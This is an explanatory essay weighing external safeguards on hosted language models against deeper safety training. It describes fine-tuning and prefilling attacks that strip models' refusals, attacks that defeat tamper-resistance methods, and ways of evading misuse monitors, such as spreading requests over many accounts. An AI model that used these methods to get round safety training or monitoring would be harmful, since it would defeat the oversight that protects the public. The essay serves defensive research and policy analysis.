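# External safeguards for language models with shallow safety training: the case for and against relying on them

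## Shallow safety training and where safeguards can sit

A company that offers a large language model (the provider) can protect against misuse in two places. It can train the model to behave safely, for instance to refuse requests for help with a weapon. The resulting safe behaviour is called model-level safety. The provider can also surround the model, without changing it, with external safeguards (which engineers also call system-level safeguards). These are software that checks requests and replies, rules on who may open an account, and staff who look for abuse and close the accounts behind it.

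Researchers have known since 2023 that a little further training can remove a model's refusals. Some conclude that working on safeguards outside the model does more good, while others conclude that safety training has to change the model more deeply. Both positions start from the same few facts about how training works.

### How a model comes to refuse

A language model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It produces a reply by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts.

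During pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model can plausibly continue almost any text, including a request for burglary instructions, because the prediction task does not distinguish harmful text from harmless text. The developer then trains the model to be useful and safe. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good answers written by people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it then generates its own answers, and a scoring system built from human preferences rewards the better ones. Safety training is the part of this work that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Researchers call it "safety alignment" and call a model that has gone through it "aligned".

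Fine-tuning, in the broad sense, is any further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Customers want it as well as developers: an insurer may need letters in its own style, a hospital may need notes in a fixed format. Given prompts $u_i$ and desired answers $a_i$, training looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights $\theta$ that minimises

$$-\sum_i \log p(a_i \mid u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta),$$

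in other words a change that makes the desired answers more probable. The formula has no term for keeping old refusals intact. A fine-tuning service is a paid interface through which customers have a provider's model trained in this way on their own data, without receiving the weights.

### Two findings behind the word "shallow"

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether models still refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning, including through the service OpenAI had recently opened for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They wrote a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade every reply from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of replies with the worst grade. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 1.8% to 88.8% after five passes over ten harmful examples, which cost less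 than $0.20. The rate for Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight Meta model that anyone can download, run and alter, rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.3% with fifty. The training examples did not overlap with the benchmark, so the models had largely stopped refusing harmful requests rather than just memorising a few forbidden answers.

Two further results from the same experiments matter for everything that a provider might do about it. Ten examples that contained nothing openly harmful, and that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag, took GPT-3.5 Turbo from 0% to 87.3%. And customers with no bad intentions lost some safety too. One pass over Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8% and that of Llama-2 from 0.3% to 16.1%. With Dolly, a similar collection, the rates rose from 4.5% to 23.9% and from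 0.6% to 12.1%. (The starting points differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model.)

Qi and colleagues pointed out that developers use thousands or millions of examples for safety training, while the ten-example job on Llama-2 took only five gradient steps (small adjustments of the weights). They suggested that safety training changes a model only near the surface. The harmfulness rate is based on GPT-4's judgment of whether the model complied, and is little evidence of whether the instructions in a reply would work. The figures also describe the service as it was in 2023. The researchers told OpenAI of their results before publication, and OpenAI may have changed its checks since.

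Why so few steps suffice was the subject of a second paper from an overlapping group. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared aligned models with their own base models, one position in the reply at a time. They took harmful answers to the 330 instructions, gave both models the same instruction $x$ and the same first tokens of the answer $y_{<k}$, and measured how far apart the two predictions for the next token were:

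$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\ \|\ \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big).$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. For Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, it was high over the first few tokens and much lower after them. So some way into a harmful answer, the aligned model predicts nearly what the base model would have predicted. Accordingly, when the researchers supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

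Even without safety training, base models tend to continue a refusal once it has begun. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the test instructions. When researchers made its reply begin with "I cannot", the rate fell to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%. For the Gemma base model, the corresponding figures were 85.4%, 8.7% and 1.0%. The models evidently learned this in pretraining, so safety training can achieve a good score by making the opening words of a refusal likely and leaving the rest of the model's behavior as it was. Consistent with this, the aligned Llama-2 model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases.

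Shallow safety training now commonly means safety training that changes little of a model's behaviour, mostly the first words of a reply, so further training easily undoes it. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The predictions for the first tokens changed most. Qi and colleagues do not claim that shallowness explains every weakness of aligned models.

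### Why the training concentrates there

Safety training is shallow partly because of its training material, as Qi and colleagues point out. People who write example answers do not start to explain a crime and then break off to refuse, so a model that imitates them has no late refusals to learn from. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover.

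Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a more general explanation, which would hold even if every training example were a complete refusal of several hundred tokens. Training changes the weights most where the model predicts poorly. After "I cannot help with", the base model already predicts the rest of a refusal well, so training on the rest changes the weights little. If, from some position onwards, the base model gives the correct next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, then the gradient of its prediction there, which measures how strongly training can change the weights, is less than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ is a constant, and so approaches zero as $\epsilon$ does.

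Lyu and colleagues tested how well the assumption fits real models, using 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first positions for both kinds of answer, then levelled off around 0.5, far below 1. At that value $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and the bound equals $C$, so the theorem no longer rules anything out. They therefore treat the measurement as support for a softer version of their assumption. The bound also describes only the start of safety training, when the weights are still those of the base model. The mechanism is plausible and the data fit its direction, but the proof covers an idealised case.

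### Whether current models still show the effect

Shallow safety training is hard to measure directly in leading hosted models, because the comparison requires the base model, the aligned model and the token probabilities of both, which providers do not usually release. The direct measurements therefore come from small open-weight models of 2023 and 2024. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) found the familiar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence between the base and aligned models fell from about 1.8 at the start of the reply to about 0.5 within twenty tokens.

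Papers from 2026 still take the effect for granted. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) describes it as a known property of current models, based on earlier work by Qi and colleagues. Its own measurements are of a model with a different design, which assesses the request before deciding. In that model, the divergence that training causes spreads over the whole assessment and peaks near the decision. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) addresses the related question of which words carry safe behaviour. It ranks tokens by how much an aligned model's confidence in them differs from the base model's and treats the top 50 as "safety tokens". It leaves open how far into a reply the safe behaviour extends.

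Models differ in how well they resist attacks. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared open-weight families under a range of attacks and ranked OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Gemma as the safest, and Seed-OSS, the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral as the most vulnerable. Two versions of Qwen3-Next that share a base model scored very differently, which suggests that training after pretraining accounts for much of the difference. However, resistance to attack does not measure how deep the safety training goes. Shallow safety training is well documented in open-weight models up to 2024 and likely in successors trained by the same methods, but it is still an open question whether the leading hosted models of 2026 have it. Attempts to train it away have had mixed success.

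### The path of a request

Suppose a customer's program sends a hosted model a question about pesticides. The request includes a key that links it to an account, and so to whatever the provider learned at sign-up. That may be only an e-mail address and a payment card, or it may include a verified identity and employer. Some providers run a trusted access program, which gives vetted customers a model with fewer restrictions.

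A classifier is a separate, usually smaller system that judges whether a request or reply is harmful and can block it. One classifier can check the question before the model starts to answer. If it flags the question, the provider can refuse or send the question to a less capable model as a fallback. A flag on a harmless question is a false positive. A question that passes goes to the main model, which is the only stage where safety training has an effect. A second classifier can then check the reply, either once it is complete or while the model is producing it, and cut it off if it is harmful.

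After a model has replied, the provider can still check stored records for misuse. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, mentions that one of the company's interfaces stores replies for 30 days by default. This storage is for customers' convenience, and records kept to detect abuse can follow different rules. Stored traffic allows a provider to look for patterns in an account's requests over weeks, or across several linked accounts, whereas a classifier that screens incoming requests may judge each one only in isolation. If the pattern points to misuse, the provider can warn the customer, limit the account or close it.

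Not every provider runs every step, but the components are no longer experimental. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on the use of models, and finds that the underlying technology for fifteen of them is already in commercial use. The paper rates whether the technology is available, which is a lower bar than whether it withstands a determined opponent.

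### The path of a fine-tuning job

A fine-tuning job passes other checkpoints. Before training, the provider can inspect the file of examples that the customer uploads. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a procedure in which the job fails at this stage if the data contain violent, sexual, hateful or self-harm content above a set severity. OpenAI also checks training data, and customers know about this check mainly from its rejections. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports the error "unsafe training file" for data they describe as clean, and asks what triggered it.

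If the file passes, the provider trains the model and then tests it. Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model and scores its replies in the same categories of harm. OpenAI tests across 13 categories, including illicit advice, harassment and instructions for self-harm, each with its own threshold. Both companies withhold a model that fails and tell the customer which categories it failed. Microsoft's customers cannot adjust the thresholds, and the service stores only whether the model is deployable. Once a model passes, the customer can send it requests, which follow the path described above. The weights stay with the provider. Microsoft, for example, does not allow customers to download the finished model from its service for fine-tuning without dedicated hardware.

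This second path is narrowing at OpenAI, whose service was tested in the 2023 experiments. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI stopped new users from creating fine-tuning jobs, and on July 2 it did the same for organisations without recent use. Its remaining customers lose the option on January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

### Which controls remain in which situation

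Fine-tuning services fall between closed and open models. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI, 2024) noted in a policy brief on the 2023 experiments that these services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open models, although customers never get access to the weights. Ansari distinguishes the protections inside a model, which fine-tuning can remove, from the controls a platform runs outside it, which can persist. Those outside controls apply only to requests that pass through the platform. A company that hosts someone else's open-weight model can run its own safeguards, but a person who runs the model on private hardware need not run any. The table shows what the original provider still controls in four situations.

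| Situation | Who holds the weights | Classifiers, logs and bans | Checks on further training | Model-level safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Provider | On all use | Provider does all the training | As the provider trained it |
| Fine-tuning service | Provider | On all use | Data check before, retest after | Customer's data can weaken it |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | Only on the provider's own service | None on downloaded copies | Any holder can train it away |
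| Stolen weights | Provider and thief | Only on the provider's own service | None on the stolen copy | The thief can train it away |

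## The case for relying on external safeguards

Two pairs of researchers made the case for external safeguards in early 2024. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued that a model lacks the information to recognise most misuse, however well its developer trains it. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that a provider can contain misuse, including catastrophic misuse, even if attackers know how to trick its models.

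### What a model cannot see

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) uses phishing as its first example. A phishing email might remind an employee of an urgent deadline and ask them to open an attachment. The harm comes from the attachment, which the model that wrote the email has no access to. To be sure of never writing a phishing email, the model would have to refuse to write any emails, including those of honest marketers. Biology has the same difficulty, because most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask concerns general laboratory work. A propagandist can have a model summarise true news stories and then add the misleading context himself. None of these people has to get past the model's safety training, so the argument would hold even if that training were perfect.

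It runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether an answer does harm often depends on who asked for it and what they do with it.
2. The model sees the request and little else, because an attacker can withhold the rest.
3. A model that cannot tell a harmful request from an identical harmless one has to answer both or refuse both.
4. For most such requests, refusing both costs more than it prevents.
5. Therefore defences against misuse must lie mainly outside the model.

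Nobody can tell a harmful email from an identical harmless one without knowing more about the sender, so the argument depends mainly on how much is lost when a model refuses harmless requests, and that varies with the subject. Narayanan and Kapoor exempt AI-generated sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They first exempted intimate images made without consent as well, but withdrew the example because a model cannot know whether the person agreed. They added, however, that many developers refuse to generate any nudes and that this is a worthwhile tradeoff, which concedes that a blanket refusal can be right where the harmless uses matter less.

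Restricting the model itself can also be right where the harm is very large. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* favors measures that limit or repair harm, but accepts fairly blunt restrictions on a model's abilities if misuse could be severe. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, likewise rejects any general rule and would place each measure where it works best. The premise about cost is convincing for email but doubtful for virology.

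A developer could instead try to give the model more of the context it lacks by letting it access more of the user's data. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this would expose personal data to theft and break the basic computer security rule that each component should get only the access it needs.

Their conclusion also supports only some of a provider's safeguards. A classifier that reads one request and one reply has no more information about the sender than the model has, so it too will either block the marketer or help the fraudster. Narayanan and Kapoor chiefly recommend defences at the place where an attacker uses the output, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They made the point again in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), and in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) they proposed better screening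 of orders for synthetic DNA and security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids. Most of these defences belong to someone other than the model's provider.

Among the safeguards that a provider runs, the argument best supports account-level detection, which means looking for misuse in an account's activity over time. An analyst reviewing an account may be able to examine hundreds of requests and sometimes an actual attack, such as a disinformation campaign that used the model's text. Narayanan and Kapoor consider detecting misuse this way technically far easier than building safety into the model.

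### Many chances to catch one attacker

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. In Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* (first published in January 2024), Greenblatt and Shlegeris assume that future models will resist jailbreaks no better than GPT-4 and Claude 2 did, and ask what a provider could still do to manage catastrophic misuse.

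Their plan against biological weapons starts with the training data. The developer removes biology from it, especially virology and synthetic biology, so that the ordinary model learns little about the subject. Customers who need biology use a separate model that has this knowledge, after proving their identity, for example with a passport. They pay perhaps five times as much. Several monitoring models check the traffic. They are trained differently, and some receive only the request or only the reply, so a trick that works on one may not work on the rest. Human experts read the exchanges that score as most suspicious. The provider permanently bans anyone who seeks a weapon or tries a jailbreak, and refers suspected terrorists to the FBI. An automated system follows the forums where people share jailbreaks, tests the new ones and prepares updates to the monitors for staff to approve.

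The reasoning behind the plan is this:

1. A group that wants a model's help with a biological weapon has to make many requests, probably hundreds.
2. The monitors have at least a modest chance of catching each one.
3. One catch ends the attempt, because the provider knows who the customer is.
4. Therefore the attempt will very probably fail, even if the model would have answered every request.

If the monitors catch each request with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the attacker needs $n$ requests, the chance of catching the attacker in time is

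$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Greenblatt and Shlegeris assume that experts can read only the most suspicious 0.1% of requests, and that each harmful request has a probability of $p = 0.05$ of being caught. Over $n = 100$ harmful requests, the chance of catching at least one is then 99.4%. On these assumptions, a monitor that misses 19 out of 20 harmful requests is good enough to detect that someone is making them, though it would be useless for blocking them individually.

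The number of requests is the weakest premise, as Greenblatt and Shlegeris acknowledge. In a note, they consider a model whose answers are so good that 1 to 30 requests would be dangerous. They doubt that this would help much with a weapon, but say that it might be a crux. The chance of detection falls to 79% with 30 requests and to 40% with 10. Models also do far more per request than they did in 2024. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in June 2026 that one of them had carried out over a week of largely autonomous genomics research. A monitor can still inspect each step of such work, so it may now make more sense for the calculation to count steps instead of requests. Even so, it is now less plausible that a struggling amateur would need to ask hundreds of separate questions.

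Independence between detections matters just as much. Suppose half of attackers have a method that the monitors never detect, while the monitors detect 10% of the other half's requests. The average detection rate is still 5% per request, but the provider now catches about half of the attackers instead of 99.4%. Varied monitors are supposed to prevent this, as is the threat of a ban, which discourages experimenting on the live service. But attackers can experiment elsewhere. Greenblatt and Shlegeris therefore want teams of biologists and language-model experts to attack the system after practising on open models. They would trust it only if such a team could not make about 50 varied requests without a very high risk of detection.

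They also consider 200 independent attackers, each with a 0.6% chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. To address this, they set a rule in advance that the provider must shut down the biology service or make it substantially more reliable if the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts based on the company's models.

For cybercrime, a provider can tolerate more criminal requests, but identity checks are harder to impose. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest that keeping damage under $100 million might only require keeping criminal requests under 100,000, at about $1,000 of damage per request. But a developer cannot easily remove hacking ability from its main model, and may be unable to require a passport from every user. Without that check, a banned criminal could return under another name. In that case, Greenblatt and Shlegeris propose that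 the provider estimate the total damage and introduce identity checks once it passes a threshold.

### A strong and a weak bet

Both arguments support external safeguards, but it is easy to conclude too much from them. A provider can rely on external safeguards in a weak sense, by keeping its safety training as one layer of protection and putting additional effort into safeguards outside the model, or in a strong sense, by no longer trying to deepen the training.

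Suppose that safety training stops a share $t$ of harmful requests and that external safeguards stop a share $e$ of those that remain. The share that gets through is

$$(1-t)(1-e).$$

Halving either $1-t$ or $1-e$ halves their product. The weak bet is therefore that a provider can at present halve $1-e$ with less effort than $1-t$. The strong bet requires much more, that no feasible work on training would reduce $1-t$ further or that the reduction would not matter. Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can push $t$ towards zero, and the product then depends almost entirely on $e$.

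In the formula, $e$ is the share of requests that external safeguards stop among those that have already got past the training, a condition that the usual talk of layers leaves out. If the same trick defeats both the training and the safeguards, $e$ may be far lower than a test on ordinary harmful requests suggests. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises this problem for alignment techniques, which may fail independently or together.

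Narayanan and Kapoor hold the weak form. They write that aligning models is not useless and that jailbreaks are potentially fixable. Their argument applies even to a perfectly trained model, so it does not show whether better training is attainable. Greenblatt and Shlegeris are closer to the strong form, since training the model to refuse "isn't very key" to their plan. But they keep that training in the plan and add that more robust models would still help considerably. Their plan also depends on changing the model itself by removing biological knowledge, though this is different from training it to refuse.

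Educated Guesswork's *AI security policy* comes closer still, stating that "It is not practical to prevent model misuse by sophisticated users." It recommends dealing with the downstream effects of misuse. But it also calls guardrails on hosted models "modestly effective", which is a reason to keep them. None of these sources argues that a provider should give up on deeper safety training, and their premises do not imply it.

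### One model in two forms

The clearest practical case is a release by Anthropic on June 9, 2026. In April the company had restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of cybersecurity defenders because the model's hacking skills were too dangerous for general release. Anthropic hoped to offer such abilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough. It then released a successor in two configurations with the same weights. The public received Claude Fable 5, which has classifiers that cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Fable's outputs to copy its abilities). The vetted defenders received Claude Mythos 5, which doesn't have the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a third configuration, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on.

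Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the cyber safeguards. A probe, which is a detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The system uses both results to decide whether to block a request. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request falls back to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is told. Developers who call Fable from their own software get a refusal with a reason unless they have set up a fallback. According to Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. The company also keeps all traffic, including that of business customers, for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests.

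Much depends on these safeguards. In a test of exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of 250 attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Fable has the same weights as Mythos, so the classifiers account for the difference between what the public and the vetted defenders can do. In another test of exploit development, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. These figures are Anthropic's, from tests in which nobody tried to evade the safeguards.

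The release shows two advantages of external safeguards that neither 2024 essay stresses. Defenders and criminals ask for the same analysis of the same software, so if Anthropic had trained the model to refuse it, defenders would have lost it too, or the company would have needed a second model. External safeguards can treat two customers differently without changing the weights, which supplies some of the missing context that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

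Developers can also change external safeguards quickly. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* (2026) mentions that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after launch but got a normal answer soon afterwards. Anthropic had also planned to quietly make Fable less useful for building rival language models. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* (2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepted the visible classifiers but called the hidden limits misleading to users. Anthropic replaced the hidden limits with a visible fallback within two days. The same flexibility gives a company a lot of discretion over what its customers may do.

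In biology, Anthropic chose something close to the blanket refusal that Narayanan and Kapoor had thought too restrictive. For now, Fable sends most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. This fallback makes overblocking less harmful, since a student still gets an answer. The stakes have also risen, because Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced attackers.

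All this is still the weak bet, because Anthropic continues to train its models to decline harmful requests. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists that training alongside testing, real-time classifiers, action against accounts and longer-term monitoring. Anthropic calls its approach to Fable defence in depth, meaning that it uses several layers so that one failure is not decisive. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, which accompanied the temporary withdrawal of both models in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it suspects no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks. It aims instead to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to notice and stop successful ones quickly.

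OpenAI's fine-tuning service likewise combines trained refusals with external checks. Downloaded copies of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, however, include only the safety training.

### What the bet depends on

Whether external safeguards deserve the next unit of effort depends on five questions, most of which researchers can test.

- Can developers make safety training deep at an acceptable cost? If refusals could survive fine-tuning and jailbreaks cheaply, even the weak bet would lose much of its appeal.
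- Do classifiers hold when skilled people try to get past them? Greenblatt and Shlegeris can live with a monitor that misses most harmful requests, but only if its failures are not all on the same attackers. Fable's classifiers have to do more, because a single missed exchange may already contain a working exploit.
- Can a provider police fine-tuning? Greenblatt and Shlegeris thought that it makes their plan notably more complicated, since a customer could teach the model something the monitors do not know. They suggested limiting the fine-tuning of powerful models to large corporate contracts.
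- Can a provider identify its customers and recognise patterns of misuse? The 99.4% assumes one identity per attacker. If an attacker spreads the 100 requests over 20 unconnected accounts, each account has a 23% chance of detection, and a ban costs the attacker at most five requests. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2024 that developers disclosed too little for anyone to know how well monitoring worked.
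- What remains once the weights leave the provider? Greenblatt and Shlegeris state that their plan does not help at all with open models. Anthropic concedes that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Kapoor and Narayanan put open-weight models only months behind the best closed ones, so in their view restricted access mainly buys time to strengthen defences elsewhere.

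## The case for deeper safety training, and how far it has got

Classifiers, logs and bans stay with the provider, so when someone downloads or steals a model's weights, the only protection left is the safe behaviour trained into them. For O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, the main difficulty with open-weight models is that anyone who has one can alter it at will. Safety therefore has to be in the weights and hard to remove if it is to matter after release.

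Those who want deeper training also regard shallowness as a fault of current methods, which better methods could correct. Qi and colleagues describe it as a shortcut. The probability that a model gives a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is the probability of the first token times the probability of everything after it:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

If training reduces the first factor to zero, the product is zero, even if the second factor is still 1. The model then passes every test that begins with the request, although training has changed nothing beyond the first token. A deeper method would have to lower the later factors too.

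This position is compatible with using external safeguards, and O'Brien and colleagues themselves recommend several layers. The dispute is over whether more work on safety training can achieve much. Researchers have tried to deepen this training in three main ways.

### Teaching a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues wrote 256 training examples in which a harmful request is followed by the beginning of a harmful answer and then, abruptly, by a refusal. If $r$ is the refusal and $h_{\le k}$ the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, the training minimises

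$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big].$$

The first term makes the model more likely to refuse even after a harmful start. Half the time $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise between 1 and 100. The second term pairs harmless requests $x'$ with the original model's answers $y'$, so that the model keeps its normal behaviour. Qi and colleagues gave the first term a weight of $\alpha = 0.2$.

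Training on ordinary refusals teaches a model little beyond their opening words, because the base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun. After a harmful beginning, the base model is likely to produce more harmful text, so a training example that refuses at that point produces a large error for training to correct.

Qi and colleagues could not repeat Meta's safety training from the start, so they trained the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat further. When they supplied the first 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the original model gave harmful replies in 42% to 57% of cases and the new one in 3% to 5%. The success rates of two other kinds of jailbreak on the 330 test instructions also fell, from 36.5% to 18.4% and from 54.9% to 11.3%. The model lost little general ability. Its score for following instructions fell from 51.8 to 49.5, and its scores on five other benchmarks changed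 by 1.3 points or less.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples still removed the refusals. The new model's safety training was only slightly more durable, mainly when the fine-tuning data were harmless. Safety training that reaches far into a reply can therefore still be easy to undo. That reach is already useful in a hosted model that nobody else can train, but resistance to fine-tuning matters more for a fine-tuning service or an open-weight model.

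Qi and colleagues then tried to protect the first few tokens during fine-tuning. In ordinary fine-tuning, every token of a customer's example pulls on the weights with full force. They multiplied the pull of token $t$ by

$$w_t = 2\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the model before fine-tuning and $\pi_\theta$ the model as it changes. At first the two agree and $w_t$ is 1. As fine-tuning makes a token more probable than it used to be, $w_t$ shrinks, and it shrinks faster if $\beta_t$ is large. They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become about 7.4 times as probable as before, its pull is down to 4% where $\beta_t$ is 2, but still 90% where it is 0.1. The customer's data can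 thus change most of the reply while its opening stays nearly fixed.

When fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples without this constraint, Llama-2 gave harmful replies to 88.9% of the test instructions, compared with 4.6% when the constraint was used. For Gemma, the figures were 81.6% and 1.9%. The constraint lowered scores on three ordinary tasks by at most 4.3 points. These are good results for a provider that runs the training itself, but the method protects shallow safety training instead of deepening it, and someone who holds the weights can train without the constraint.

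Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, doubt that recovery examples go far enough. They argue that such examples teach a model to change course only once, and would not prepare it for replies in which harmful content keeps returning. They also think that a model learns to judge safety only as a by-product of learning to answer well, so other aims, such as tone and phrasing, dilute that judgement. They added a special token used only to classify the request, and later the reply so far, as harmless or malicious. The model repeats this classification at selected points while it writes, which adds less than 20% overhead.

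Li and Kim's version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 1.2% of test instructions after researchers supplied a harmful opening, compared with 60.9% for Meta's chat version. In effect, they built a classifier into the model. Unlike an external classifier, it is distributed with the weights, but anyone who has the weights can run the model without it.

### Training meant to survive further training

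A more direct approach is to prepare the model for the attack. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues introduced a method called TAR. At each stage of training, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, as an attacker would, and measures how harmful the copy has become. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the next attacked copy will still prefer to refuse. In simplified form, training minimises

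$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{harm}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda\, L_{\text{keep}}(\theta),$$

where $L_{\text{harm}}$ is high if the attacked copy prefers harmful answers and $L_{\text{keep}}$ is high if the model loses its ordinary abilities. A related method from 2025, SEAM, instead tries to make harmful fine-tuning self-defeating. It arranges the weights so that any step towards harmful answers is also a step away from good ordinary ones, and an attacker ends up with a model that is bad at everything.

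TAR's weak point is that it averages only over attacks the developer thought to simulate. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) reassessed the method. O'Brien and colleagues report that Qi's team and another team found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning, made the model's language less fluent and damaged abilities it should have left alone. They left TAR out of their own comparison because it was expensive and delicate to run.

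Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that an attacker seldom needs to teach a model anything harmful, because it learned plenty in pretraining. They trained two safeguards, TAR and SEAM, into small open-weight models and found that two simple attacks without any fine-tuning produced harmful replies in 16% to 96% of cases. TAR resisted the attacks better than SEAM. On one benchmark with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the strongest attack succeeded on 86% of requests with no safeguard, 73% with SEAM and 28% with TAR. On another benchmark, however, the TAR model gave harmful replies to 29% of requests without any attack, compared with 7% for the unprotected model. Both safeguards also tended to make the models worse at following ordinary instructions.

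Kuo and colleagues added one of these attacks to the training, which lowered attack success rates by 10% to 20%. This is a real gain, but the training again prepares the model for a known attack. Claims of durability are also hard to compare, because each paper chooses its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation. It offers a common set of nine attacks and tests them on 21 open-weight models.

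### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

When training only suppresses knowledge, that knowledge stays in the model and may be recovered. To keep it out from the start, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, after filtering out material related to biological weapons.

The filter had two stages. The first searched for key terms taken from 24,453 biology documents and let through every text with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total. In the second, a small classifier could check the remaining texts and restore those it classed as harmless. The strict version skipped the second stage and discarded all the remaining texts. A milder version used the classifier only in the last phase of training. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

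O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on harmless biology that borders on weapons work. Many of these questions are easy to guess. For example, always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% right. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices without the question, and made a second test in which the model rates each answer without being shown the others. On this second test, the filtered models scored at chance. Their general knowledge was no worse than that of an unfiltered model.

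The filtered models then went through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, which the University of Oxford (2025) described as up to 25,000 papers. They withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore any of the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics.

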